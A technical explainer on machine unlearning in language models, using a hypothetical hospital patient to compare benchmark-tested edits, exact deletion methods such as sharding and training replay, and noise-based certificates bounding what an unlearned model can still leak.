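# Provable limits on what an unlearned language model can still leak, and whether they suffice for safety-critical use

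## What it means to unlearn, and what a leakage guarantee has to say

Machine unlearning tries to remove chosen data or knowledge from a trained model, ideally without retraining it from scratch. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces interest in the field to around 2016 and the "right to erasure" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Interest later spread to removing copyrighted material and hazardous knowledge. Unlearning is harder in large language models, the programs behind chatbots, because they learn from enormous collections of text and nobody can locate a given document in the model.

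Most unlearning methods for language models are supported only by test results. A few come with a guarantee, which is a mathematical or statistical limit on leakage. Leakage is the information about the deleted material that someone can still obtain from the model after unlearning.

### What happens to a patient's record

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a language model, which means training an existing model further, on 10,000 of its own discharge letters so that it can draft new ones. One letter says that a patient, Anna Keller, has HIV. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the letters, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, which are several billion numbers, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Whatever the model retains of Keller's letter is spread across parameters that thousands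 of other letters also changed, rather than stored as a separate document.

To write, the model computes such probabilities again, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer y₁, …, yₘ to a prompt x is therefore a product:

P(y₁, …, yₘ | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives one fixed answer per prompt. Deployed systems mostly draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If a prompt about Anna Keller's medication yields a harmless answer with probability 97% and her diagnosis with probability 3%, a greedy test may never reveal the diagnosis, but someone who samples a hundred answers should expect about three leaks. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language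 Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) reports that plain sampling recovered supposedly unlearned information from models treated with every leading unlearning method it tested.

Now Anna Keller asks the hospital to erase her data, and the hospital deletes her letter from its file server. The model's parameters don't change, so it answers as before. Her data can't be deleted from the model like a row from a database, because nobody can pick out the part of the parameters that a single example produced. The hospital might instead install a filter that blocks any answer containing her name. The filter changes what users see but leaves the parameters alone, which is why Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal (taking out the influence of training data) from suppression (making unwanted output less likely).

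Medical models seem to retain some kinds of detail more than others. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) covers models fine-tuned on German hospital records, including 26,306 clinical reports from an orthopaedics department in Munich. Memorized personal names remained at risk of extraction, but dates and postal codes could become harder to extract than before fine-tuning.

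### Records, facts and capabilities

Anna Keller's letter is a training record, meaning a specific piece of text the model was trained on. Records are the easiest target to specify because anyone who holds the training data can look them up.

The fact that Anna Keller has HIV is a different target. It may also appear in a referral letter or her husband's file, and a model can also piece a fact together from others. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, one training sentence places Carlos at Susan's house on Thursday and another places Susan's home in Philadelphia. A model can combine them to state that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, which appears in no document. Facts also have no fixed wording, so a model that no longer gives out a fact under the original question may do so under a paraphrased or indirect one. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) call this failure under-forgetting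 in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*. The opposite failure is the loss of unrelated facts that the model should have kept.

A capability is a still wider target. It is a skill that a model draws from a large body of material, such as diagnosing from symptoms or troubleshooting the culture of a dangerous virus, and no list of documents defines it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, describe a developer that must unlearn mathematical reasoning examples it had no right to use. If the edited model fails on those exact problems but still solves similar ones, the skill it gained from them may have survived. They would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for records and call the rest suppression, editing or obfuscation. Their terms are probably clearer, but the wider usage has stuck, so a reader has to check the target of a claim before looking at its number.

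### The retrained model as a yardstick

When the goal is to unlearn records, the records to delete are called the forget set (here, one letter), and the remaining training data is the retain set. The natural standard of success is a retrained model, which is produced by running the same training procedure on the retain set alone. Because training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, this procedure yields a distribution over possible models. Exact unlearning means that the model after deletion has the same distribution as a retrained model. Approximate unlearning covers edits that take less computation and aim to come close, and (ε, δ)-unlearning adds a proven limit on the remaining difference.

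This standard works poorly for facts and capabilities, because someone must first decide which documents they come from. Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman to show how arbitrary that decision can get. Excluding only the copyrighted images leaves in photographs of people in Spiderman Halloween costumes, while excluding everything to do with spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue removes far too much.

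A retrained model can also leak information. It still contains patterns from patients who resemble Anna Keller, and an attacker who types in her age, address and other public details may get back a correct inference about her health. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) reports an audit of a model trained on electronic health records. Reconstruction of a patient's history improved as the attacker supplied more context, but it hardly differed between patients in the training data and patients outside it. The clearest sign of memorization was a weak trace, visible across a group of patients, of random labels that the researchers had planted in the records. The audit covered only one model and one set of attacks, but it suggests that an attacker could still infer much of the same information about a patient after that patient's record was perfectly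 deleted.

### Common edits and how researchers test them

Retraining a large model for the sake of one letter is rarely affordable, so most practical methods edit the existing parameters.

Gradient ascent reverses training by adjusting the model's parameters to make the text in the forget set less probable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, traced its main defect to updates that do not weaken once the model has lost the text. The updates continue until the model produces gibberish on other subjects as well.

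Zhang and colleagues propose negative preference optimization (NPO) as a remedy. It minimizes the average over the forget set of (2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β), where p is the probability of the forgotten text under the edited model, p₀ is its probability under the original model, and β is a positive constant. The pressure to lower p weakens as p falls, and they show in theory that the model moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than with gradient ascent.

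Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) in *The WMDP Benchmark*. RMU changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes between prompt and answer. According to *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), RMU redirects activations on unwanted text towards a fixed random vector and keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values.

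None of these edits comes with a proof about what remains. Researchers compare them on benchmarks, of which three recur throughout the literature.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) provides 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 authors that GPT-4 invented, so a model can have learned the facts only from this data. The task is to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The main score is based on how probable wrong answers are relative to the right one, and a statistical test compares this ratio in the unlearned model and a retrained model.

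*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests unlearning on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. The edited model should not reproduce the deleted text, answer questions about it or reveal that it was in the training data. It should also stay useful and cope with large forget sets and repeated deletion requests. To test whether the model reveals what it was trained on, the benchmark uses membership inference, which tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data, and compares the result with that for a retrained model.

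WMDP, which Li and colleagues published together with RMU, consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. *TULIP* (2026) lists 1,273 questions on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Unlearning succeeds if the model scores near 25%, the rate expected from guessing, and keeps its general knowledge. CUT, an earlier form of RMU, lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the biosecurity questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, and its score on a general knowledge test from 58.5% to 57.0%.

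That is a large drop, but it is a drop in capability, and WMDP has no retrained model for comparison. TOFU does make that comparison, but finding no difference on a few hundred or a few thousand questions does not show that none exists. On MUSE, suppression can even reveal that text was deleted. *GROM* (2026), which introduces a newer method of the same name, reports a privacy-leakage score of −3.80 for that method on the news articles, where a retrained model scores 0. NPO scores above 100. Under the definition Lee and colleagues use, a large positive score points to over-unlearning, meaning the edited model gives the deleted articles such abnormally low probability that they can be identified as former training data.

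### The four parts of a guarantee

Whether such gaps matter depends on the use. In a safety-critical use, a leak or a failed deletion can cause serious harm. Anna Keller could lose a job or a relationship if her diagnosis were disclosed, and no later correction could undo the disclosure. Even proof that her letter was in the training data would reveal her diagnosis if the hospital had fine-tuned its model only on patients of an HIV clinic. If a model leaks hazardous biological knowledge, the victims could be people who never appeared in any data. The operator may also have a legal duty to delete data even if no one ever extracts it.

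Benchmark results apply to such settings only to the extent that the tests covered them. According to Xu and colleagues, passing an evaluation supports a claim about the paths, conditions and times that the evaluators tested, while a formal guarantee needs a proof whose assumptions fit the model and its use. A reader needs four pieces of information to judge a guarantee.

A leakage guarantee has to specify the quantity it bounds, such as the chance that an answer leaks or the difference between two distributions of models. It also has to specify the randomness over which the probability is taken. A "1%" may refer to repeated answers to one prompt, prompts from many users, or repeated runs of a training procedure, and these are different guarantees. The threat model states what an adversary can see and do, such as send queries, compare two versions of the model, or change its parameters. It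 should also state what the adversary already knows. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) criticizes earlier tests for assuming an attacker who already holds part of the patient's note, and varies its probes with what an attacker could plausibly know. Finally, the guarantee has to state its assumptions, which can be mathematical, such as a condition on the training procedure, or practical, such as a classifier that recognizes leaks correctly.

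**"This prompt leaks in at most 1% of samples"** limits the probability that the next answer to one particular prompt leaks, given that the model picks tokens at random. If the figure was estimated from sampled answers, as in the method of Scholten and colleagues, it also needs a confidence level, such as "at most 1%, with 95% confidence", because an unlucky sample can make a leaky model look clean. The guarantee covers a person who sends this exact prompt once under the same sampling settings, but not someone who rephrases the question or asks it a hundred times. It also assumes a sound leakage detector, which is the rule, classifier or judge model that decides whether an answer reveals forgotten information. A detector that searches for "HIV" will miss an answer that names a patient's antiretroviral drugs.

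**"95% of answers are acceptable"** is vague. "Acceptable" may mean accurate or polite, and an accurate answer about Anna Keller is the one that leaks. Even if it means "reveals nothing", the 95% usually runs over prompts as well as answers, which makes it a marginal guarantee, one that holds on average over prompts but not necessarily for each prompt. If a test asks 20 questions about each of 1,000 former patients, 1,000 of the 20,000 answers may leak, and all 1,000 could concern the same 50 people. The guarantee also assumes an ordinary user whose questions resemble those in the test, so it doesn't cover an adversary who picks questions about Anna Keller.

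**"Nobody can tell this model from a retrained one."** This guarantee concerns the difference between the distributions of unlearned and retrained models, not the answers to particular prompts, and its probabilities are over the randomness in training and unlearning. "Nobody" is a demanding threat model because it includes people who can read every parameter, but it normally excludes anyone who kept a copy of the model from before the deletion. Xu and colleagues note that comparing the two versions can reveal what the operator removed. The proof also depends on assumptions about the training procedure, and the hospital must have put every copy of the letter into the forget set, because a duplicate in the retain set would shape the retrained model too. Even when true, the guarantee limits only what Anna Keller's own record adds. If a retrained model would infer her infection from her address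 and prescriptions, an unlearned model indistinguishable from it would too.

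## Exact deletion by retraining or replaying training

Exact unlearning is the strongest form of the claim that nobody can tell an unlearned model from a retrained one, because it leaves no difference to find. Write A for the training procedure, D for the full training data, F for the forget set and U for the deletion procedure. Exact unlearning requires, for every set E of possible models:

Pr[U(A(D), F) ∈ E] = Pr[A(D without F) ∈ E]

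*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) defines unlearning as producing a model from the same distribution as retraining without the deleted data. This guarantee holds however many prompts an adversary sends, but it does not cover an adversary who kept the old model. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that comparing the models from before and after an exact deletion can recover more of the deleted text than using the old model alone.

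A proof of the equality has to concern the procedure that produced the model, because nobody can confirm the equality by inspecting one model. Training twice on the same letters usually produces different parameters, and training on different letters could in principle produce the same ones.

A hospital can also define exact deletion without probabilities. If it records the order of the letters, the random seeds (the numbers from which a computer generates its random choices) and every other setting, the training run has only one possible outcome. "Exact" can then mean that the model after deletion matches the model from a reference run bit for bit. This claim holds only for one recorded run on particular hardware and software.

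Retraining from scratch on the retain set is exact by definition. The methods below take less compute, but they all need preparation during the original training, so a hospital can't apply them to a model it has already trained without that preparation.

### Retraining only the affected part

Bourtoule and colleagues' method is SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. It limits how far the influence of one record can spread. For the 10,000 discharge letters, it could work like this:

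1. The hospital splits the letters at random into 20 shards of 500 and trains a separate copy of the model on each shard. The copies never exchange updates.
2. It divides each shard into five slices of 100 letters. It trains the copy on slice 1 and saves the parameters as a checkpoint, continues on slices 1 and 2 and saves again, and so on up to all five slices.
3. When a user sends a prompt, software combines the outputs of the 20 copies, by majority vote or by averaging their probabilities.
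4. Suppose Anna Keller's letter is in slice 4 of shard 7. The hospital removes the letter, loads that shard's checkpoint from after slice 3 and repeats the training from there.

The other 19 copies were never trained on her letter, and the repaired copy restarts from parameters that predate training on it. The resulting set of 20 copies has the same distribution as one produced by SISA training from scratch on the remaining 9,999 letters. The "retrained model" in this proof is therefore another set of 20 copies, not a single model trained on all the remaining letters.

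Bourtoule and colleagues measure the work a deletion requires by the number of records the operator must retrain on. With D letters and R slices per shard, one deletion requires retraining on an average of D · (2/3 + 1/(3R)) letters per pass. In this example, that is about 367 letters, 27 times fewer than full retraining. Most of the reduction comes from sharding, since slicing alone reduces the average by a factor of at most 1.5, however many slices there are.

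Many scattered deletions are another matter. If the hospital collects K requests and handles them together, the expected cost with N letters and S shards, leaving slices aside, is:

N · (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

Handling 60 requests in one batch means retraining on about 9,480 letters, compared with 9,940 for full retraining. The saving is small because the deleted letters, though only 0.6% of the total, are spread across nearly every shard. If the hospital instead handles each request as it arrives, the 60 deletions require retraining on about 29,850 letters in total, compared with roughly 598,000 for a full retraining each time. SISA therefore helps an operator who must act on every request immediately far more than one who can wait.

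Sharding lowers accuracy because each copy of the model learns from less data. On simple classification tasks, accuracy fell by more than five percentage points once there were more than 20 shards. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, top-five accuracy (how often the right category is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 16 points, or by 12 when the researchers averaged the copies' probabilities instead of counting their votes. These models were all classifiers, and a text generator would also have to run all 20 copies for every token.

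Another weakness of SISA's proof is that it assumes people choose deletions without regard to what the published models reveal. In practice, a security researcher might name the patients whose letters a model leaks, and those patients would then ask for deletion. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) constructed a case in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* where deletions chosen this way break the guarantee. Every record occurs twice in the data, which is split at random into three shards. Each shard's model is a lookup table that gives the right label for records in its training data and a blank for all others, and the three models vote. The majority is right when the two copies of a record land in different shards, as they do for about two thirds of the records. If an adversary deletes exactly those records, the vote fails on all the remaining ones, whereas retraining with a fresh random split would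 again get about two thirds right.

In this example, the deleted records are gone from every shard, but the old split no longer looks random. Gupta and colleagues also detected the effect in ordinary neural networks on three image datasets. They prove that adding noise to the published outputs can restore a guarantee by hiding the split, although they expect the resulting numbers to be useless in most realistic settings. Much less noise was enough to defeat their attack.

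### Switching off adapters

Training 20 full copies of a large language model is too expensive for most hospitals. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) introduces S³T, which combines shards and slices with adapters, small sets of extra parameters added to a pre-trained model. S³T can use LoRA, a common type of adapter that replaces a layer's d × d weight matrix W with W + XᵀY, where X and Y each have r rows and r is much smaller than d. Training changes only X and Y, and setting either to zero restores the original layer.

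Within a shard, S³T first trains the adapter in the model's last layer on slice 1. It then freezes that adapter, trains the one in the layer before it on slices 1 and 2, and continues this way through the remaining slices. If Anna Keller's letter is in slice 3, the adapters from the first two stages can't depend on it, so the hospital can switch off the later adapters without retraining.

Deleting a letter from slice 1 would disable every adapter, so S³T trains several versions with the slices in different orders. In an example from the paper, each of three shards has four slices and four versions, trained in the orders 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. After a deletion from slice 1 of the third shard, that shard's adapters for 4, 3-4 and 2-3-4 are still usable, and the system picks 2-3-4 because it covers the most data. A later deletion from slice 2 leaves 3-4 as the best choice. The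 operator retrains from scratch only when no shard has a usable version left.

With m shards, L slices per shard and B orders, the expected number of requests before that point grows like mL · log(m · min(B, L)), compared with mL · log m for SISA. Adding more orders than slices therefore gives no further gain on this measure. In a test with five shards and 32 slices, eight orders let the system handle 1.6 times as many deletions as SISA.

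Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tried the slice-by-slice training on language models with up to 13 billion parameters and found little loss of quality. Llama 2 13B scored 51.6% on a general knowledge test after this training, compared with 51.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 50.5% before any fine-tuning. They used image classifiers to measure how performance holds up as the number of deletions grows.

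"Exact" has a narrower meaning here than in the definition above. No parameter in use depends on the deleted letter, but the model has also lost what it learned from the other letters in the disabled slices, so until the next full retraining it differs from a model trained on the whole retain set. This somewhat lowers the quality of the hospital's model but does not harm Anna Keller. A more serious limitation is that S³T covers only the fine-tuning data. If the base model's pre-training data included a newspaper article about her, switching off adapters does not remove the article's influence.

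### Replaying a recorded run

A hospital that wants a single ordinary model can record its training run and later repeat it without the deleted letter. Abdullah X (2025) built a system for this in *Unlearning at Scale*. For each small batch of records, it logs the records and their order, the random seed, the learning rate (which scales each change to the parameters), the update number and whether the batch completes that update. The log for the largest model in the study took up about 4 megabytes, compared with 11 gigabytes for one checkpoint. A checkpoint must include the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that computes each parameter change partly from earlier ones.

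To delete Anna Keller's letter, the hospital loads the latest checkpoint from before the letter first appeared and repeats every later step from the log. A dummy text with zero weight takes the letter's place in its batch. The system adds up the errors in a batch instead of averaging them, so removing the letter doesn't rescale the other texts' contributions.

This deletion is judged against the historical run with one letter blanked out. If the hospital packed the remaining letters into new, full batches, it would get a different model. Abdullah X confirmed this on the smallest model, where repacking changed the final parameters for all four deletion patterns. Both are legitimate ways to train without the letter, so anyone claiming bitwise exactness has to specify which one they are using as the reference.

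The proof is that two deterministic runs with the same starting state and inputs must end in the same state. The experiments tested whether real training software behaves that way. One run kept the original data but gave the forgotten records zero weight, and the other used a copy of the data without them. The parameters and the optimizer state matched bit for bit in every case. But both runs share most of their code, so the comparison could miss an error that affects them equally.

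| Model | Graphics processor | Records deleted | Original run | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | RTX A6000 | 1,013 of 20,256 | 370 s | 311 s |
| Llama 3.2 1B | RTX A6000 | 400 of 4,000 | 1,723 s | 1,715 s |
| Pythia 2.8B | A100 80GB | 1,013 of 20,256 | 3,183 s | 3,136 s |

Replay saves little when the deleted records are scattered, because one of them usually appears early. For m records at random positions in a single pass over the data, replay covers about m/(m + 1) of the run on average, even with a checkpoint just before the first deleted record. That is half the run for one record and 95% for 20. Replay saves even less when training makes several passes, because every record appears in the first pass. With five passes, deleting a single record would take about 90% of the original run.

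Bitwise equality also doesn't guarantee a visible change in the model's answers. The Llama model's scores on the 400 forgotten TOFU questions had almost the same distribution before and after deletion. The fine-tuning may have been too weak to teach the model those facts, but Abdullah X had no scores from before fine-tuning to check this.

The study's claim applies only to one graphics processor at a time and to the recorded hardware and software. Each experiment handled only one deletion request. With a series of requests, the hospital would also have to discard old checkpoints containing deleted letters. All three runs continued training an existing model, and none replayed the pre-training of a frontier model.

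Projects that use replay to audit training have since gone beyond some of these limits. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports reproducing 2,100 training steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. With *OPEN-1B* (2026), outsiders can repeat any single step of a one-billion-parameter pre-training run on different hardware, although the original run used many processors. Deletion is harder than such an audit. An auditor can check a few steps against saved checkpoints, but removing a record changes every later step, so the operator has to rerun them all in sequence.

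### Models built so that data can be switched off

Some newer architectures avoid retraining by giving each source of data its own part of the model. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, trained a one-billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles and treated each article as a separate source. In each layer, 500 shared neurons are active for every article, and a pseudo-random generator uses the article's title to select another 100 from a pool of 8,000. These 100 neurons receive fewer conflicting updates than the shared ones, so they tend to store details found only in that article, while the shared neurons store what many articles have in common. To unlearn an article, the operator stops activating its 100 neurons.

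Ghosal and colleagues compared the result with actual retraining, using fill-in-the-blank questions and a probability ratio like the one in TOFU. With an article's neurons off, the model lost the facts that the retrained model also lacked and kept those that appear in several articles. NPO and gradient ascent damaged related facts about as fast as the facts they were meant to remove. In a second model, trained on web text and the Harry Potter books, switching off the books' neurons matched retraining even under adversarial prompts and further training on part of the books.

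This is good evidence but not proof. Deletion is provable with SISA, S³T and replay because no parameter in use ever depended on the deleted record. Here the shared neurons process every article, and the architecture doesn't rule out that traces of a deleted article remain in them. The gap to the retrained model widened slightly when the selections of neurons overlapped more.

The switched-off neurons also still hold the article's content, and anyone with the parameters and the title could work out which ones to switch back on. An operator can permanently set them to zero, but about 75,000 articles use each neuron. Zeroing may do little damage to those articles, since on average another article shares only one or two of its 100 neurons with the deleted one, but the comparisons with retraining tested switching neurons off, not zeroing them. Deletion requests also have to match sources defined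 before training, so a model with one source per article has no set of neurons to switch off for a single person mentioned in hundreds of articles.

In *Models Designed to Forget*, Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) built a similar separation into an image classifier. Their model, MUNKEY, keeps an external memory with one entry per training image. It classifies a new image using both the image itself and the most similar entries in memory. Deleting a training image means deleting its entry, which takes almost no time. But training on that image also changed the model's main parameters, and deletion leaves those as they are. Laguna and colleagues describe the separation as a tendency the design encourages, not a formal guarantee, and they check it with membership inference. They tested the model on natural and medical images, not on text.

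### What a perfect deletion leaves behind

Suppose the hospital retrains from scratch without Anna Keller's letter, but two other documents stay in the training data. Her husband's discharge letter mentions that his wife Anna takes Biktarvy, and the hospital's prescribing guide lists Biktarvy as a treatment for HIV. Neither document states why she takes it, but a user who asks the model may well learn her diagnosis. The deletion was exact and the proof is correct, but evidence of her diagnosis remains in the retain set.

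This could happen even if the hospital's data didn't include the guide, because a general-purpose base model has probably learned what Biktarvy treats from public web pages. Deleting fine-tuning data doesn't change the base model. Ghosal and colleagues saw something similar in their Wikipedia test, where the retrained model could still answer some questions about facts found only in the deleted article.

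Retained data can also let a retrained model reproduce deleted text word for word. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token sequences that the models completed word for word from the first half. When they removed only exact copies of these sequences from the data and trained again from scratch, the new models still completed up to 40% of them. A stricter filter, which removed any passage sharing five consecutive tokens with a sequence, reduced this to about 1%, mostly regular patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a replication with another one-billion-parameter model, which also completed a significant share of the sequences missing from its training data.

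Liu and colleagues found near-duplicates in the data for every surviving sequence they looked up. This part of the problem comes from the choice of forget set, which a hospital can improve. Doctors often copy paragraphs from one letter to the next, so a search for the exact text of Anna Keller's letter would probably miss several versions of it.

Facts that a model can infer from other facts are harder to remove. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) look for the knowledge a model could use to rebuild a target fact, and unlearn some of that too. In their experiments, this produced much deeper forgetting than removing the target alone, and the models stayed useful. In Anna Keller's case, the hospital could cut the sentence about her from her husband's letter, but it could hardly remove the knowledge of what Biktarvy is for from a model that has to draft letters about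 patients who take it.

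## Certificates that an edited model is close to a retrained one

A hospital that fine-tuned its model without preparing for deletion must either retrain it or edit its parameters, and an edited model will rarely match a retrained one exactly. Researchers limit the remaining difference by proving (ε, δ)-unlearning, and they call the proof a certificate.

### What ε and δ promise

Write Ref for the procedure that produces the reference model, which never sees the forget set. With A, D, F and U as before, (ε, δ)-unlearning requires, for every forget set F and every set E of possible models:

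Pr[U(A(D), F) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Ref(D without F) ∈ E] + δ

Pr[Ref(D without F) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), F) ∈ E] + δ

The probabilities are over the random choices in training and unlearning, with the data held fixed. Setting ε and δ to zero gives exact unlearning.

The inequalities limit how well anyone can test for a deletion. Suppose an insurer obtains the hospital's model and wants to know whether the hospital deleted Anna Keller's letter from it or never trained on the letter. Any rule the insurer uses comes down to a set E of models that it flags as edited. Its true-positive rate is the probability that an edited model lands in E, and its false-positive rate is the probability that a reference model does. The first inequality then reads:

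true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a test that wrongly flags 1% of reference models can flag at most 2.7% of edited ones. If the insurer tolerates 50% false positives, the second inequality caps the test's true-positive rate at 82%. With ε = 10, a test with 1% false positives could flag more than 99.99% of edited models, so a certificate at that level guarantees very little.

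Pandey and Kulkarni (2026), in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, replace the two numbers with a curve called the trade-off function, which gives the lowest false-negative rate any test can reach at each false-positive rate.

The same limit applies even if the insurer reads every parameter and knows every other letter in the training data. It covers anything the insurer computes from the model, including answers to any number of prompts. If a reference model would reveal Keller's diagnosis in an answer with probability 0.1%, an edited one would do so with probability at most about 0.27%. But that figure is an average over many possible runs of the deletion procedure. The hospital releases only one model, which could by chance reveal the diagnosis more often to everyone who asks.

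The basic certificate covers a single released model. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) extends it to the whole sequence of models that an operator releases after successive deletions, comparing that sequence with the one that retraining after each deletion would produce. Neither this extended certificate nor exact retraining protects against an adversary who compares versions.

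### Which model serves as the reference

The definition doesn't specify Ref. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) requires only that a suitable procedure exists. The obvious choice is ordinary retraining, which Ginart and colleagues used in 2019 and Guo and colleagues in 2020. In 2021, Sekhari and colleagues instead used a retrained model to which the operator then applies the unlearning procedure with an empty forget set.

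This matters because most certified methods add random noise. If training is deterministic, retraining yields one fixed model, and a noisy edited model could never match it. The later definition adds the same noise to the retrained model, but only in the proof, so nobody has to run this step.

As a result, the certificate no longer constrains the model's quality. A procedure that replaces every model with random numbers satisfies it with ε = δ = 0, because the reference becomes random numbers too. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) therefore adds a separate condition that, when there is nothing to forget, the procedure must return a model close to the one it received. For the same reason, a value of ε means little unless the model's accuracy is reported with it.

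### Why the first proofs needed convex losses

A loss measures how badly a model fits its training data. The early certificates assumed that the loss is strongly convex. Such a loss is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point and a slope that increases with distance from that point at a rate of at least α. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights satisfies this assumption.

The bowl shape lets an operator calculate how far a deletion can move the model. Let w* be the lowest point for all n records, of which m have to go. At w*, the gradients (slopes) of all the records cancel out. The average gradient of the retained records there is therefore −m/(n − m) times the average gradient of the deleted ones. If no single record's gradient is longer than L, the retrained model lies within this distance of w*:

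m · L / (α · (n − m))

For one letter out of 10,000 and L/α = 10, that is about 0.001. The operator knows this limit without retraining anything.

Sekhari and colleagues reduce the distance further with a Newton step, which uses the curvature of the loss to jump towards the new lowest point. Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, write it as:

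w* + m/(n − m) · H⁻¹ · g

g is the average gradient of the deleted records at w*, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the retained data. If H also changes slowly, the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to (m/n)² rather than m/n. Neel and colleagues (2021) use gradient descent on the retained data instead.

The last step hides whatever distance is left. If Δ is an upper limit on it, the operator adds Gaussian noise to every parameter with standard deviation

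σ = (Δ/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

Guo and colleagues instead add the noise to the loss function during training. *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) explains that the size of the noise depends on an upper bound on the gradient that remains at the edited model.

With d parameters, the noise vector has a length of about σ√d, so the noise grows with model size. For a convex loss, the operator can compensate by optimizing until Δ is small enough. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) shows that the number of passes over the retained data grows only with the logarithm of the required precision.

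The loss of a language model has many separate low points, and two training runs can end far apart even on identical data, so no formula gives a small Δ. Koloskova and colleagues list the other assumptions that earlier proofs for non-convex losses relied on. All of these proofs require a smooth loss, most require an exact value for its smoothness, and one requires a unique best model. Few real networks can be shown to satisfy these conditions.

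### Adding noise to the finished model

Output perturbation needs no assumption about the loss at all. The hospital measures the length of the whole parameter vector and, if it exceeds a chosen limit C, scales the vector down to length C. This is called clipping. Any two clipped models are at most 2C apart, so the formula above applies with Δ = 2C:

σ = (2C/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ is 9.69 · C. A model with a billion parameters gets this much noise on each of them, so the noise vector has length

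9.69 · C · √1,000,000,000 ≈ 306,000 · C

The model's weight vector has length at most C, so the noise is about 300,000 times as large as the weights. Changing C doesn't help, because the noise scales with it.

Almost all of this noise does nothing against the insurer. The edited and retrained models differ along a single direction in parameter space, and only noise along that direction hides the difference. But the hospital can't compute that direction without the retrained model, so it has to add noise in all one billion directions.

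### Spreading the noise over fine-tuning

Koloskova and colleagues combine noise with further training on the retained data. The procedure starts by clipping the old model to length C₀. It then repeats the following update T times, where xₜ is the parameter vector, gₜ the gradient on a batch of retained records and γ the learning rate:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γ · (clip(gₜ, C₁) + λ · xₜ) + noise with standard deviation σ

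The function clip(gₜ, C₁) shortens the gradient to length C₁ if it is longer. The term λ · xₜ is a regularizer that pulls all parameters towards zero. Without it (λ = 0), the theorem guarantees (ε, δ)-unlearning, for ε below 3 log(1/δ), if

σ² = 9 · log(1/δ) / (ε² · T) · (C₀ + C₁γT)²

If we run the procedure twice, once from the old model and once from a retrained one, clipping puts the two starting points at most 2C₀ apart. Both runs use only retained data, and no clipped gradient is longer than C₁, so each of the T steps can widen the gap by at most 2γC₁. The noise therefore has to hide a total gap of up to 2C₀ + 2γC₁T. Because clipping limits the gap for any loss, the proof doesn't need the convexity that older proofs used for this purpose.

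The noise in each step hides a share a of that gap, which adds q · a²/(2σ²) to the bound on the Rényi divergence of order q, a measure of how different two distributions are. The total is smallest when the shares are equal, and is then q · (2C₀ + 2γC₁T)²/(2σ²T). A standard conversion to ε, stated in *The Unseen Threat* (2026), adds log(1/δ)/(q − 1) to this total.

Koloskova and colleagues point out that with a learning rate of γ = C₀/(C₁T), the noise per step falls towards zero as the number of steps grows. This is correct, but the steps add up. With this learning rate C₁γT equals C₀, so the theorem gives

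σ² = 36 · C₀² · log(1/δ) / (ε² · T)

The noise is independent across steps, so its variance after T steps is T times that of one step, and T cancels out of the total. The accumulated noise on each parameter has standard deviation 6 · C₀ · √log(1/δ) / ε, or about 20.4 · C₀ for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. For a model with a billion parameters, the noise vector has length 644,000 · C₀.

Each clipped gradient moves the model by at most γC₁ = C₀/T, so all T steps can move it by at most C₀, which is too little to repair damage 644,000 times that size. The total noise is about twice that of output perturbation because it must also mask the drift caused by the gradients. A much smaller learning rate would bring the noise back to about 10 · C₀ per parameter, but then the gradients would hardly move the model.

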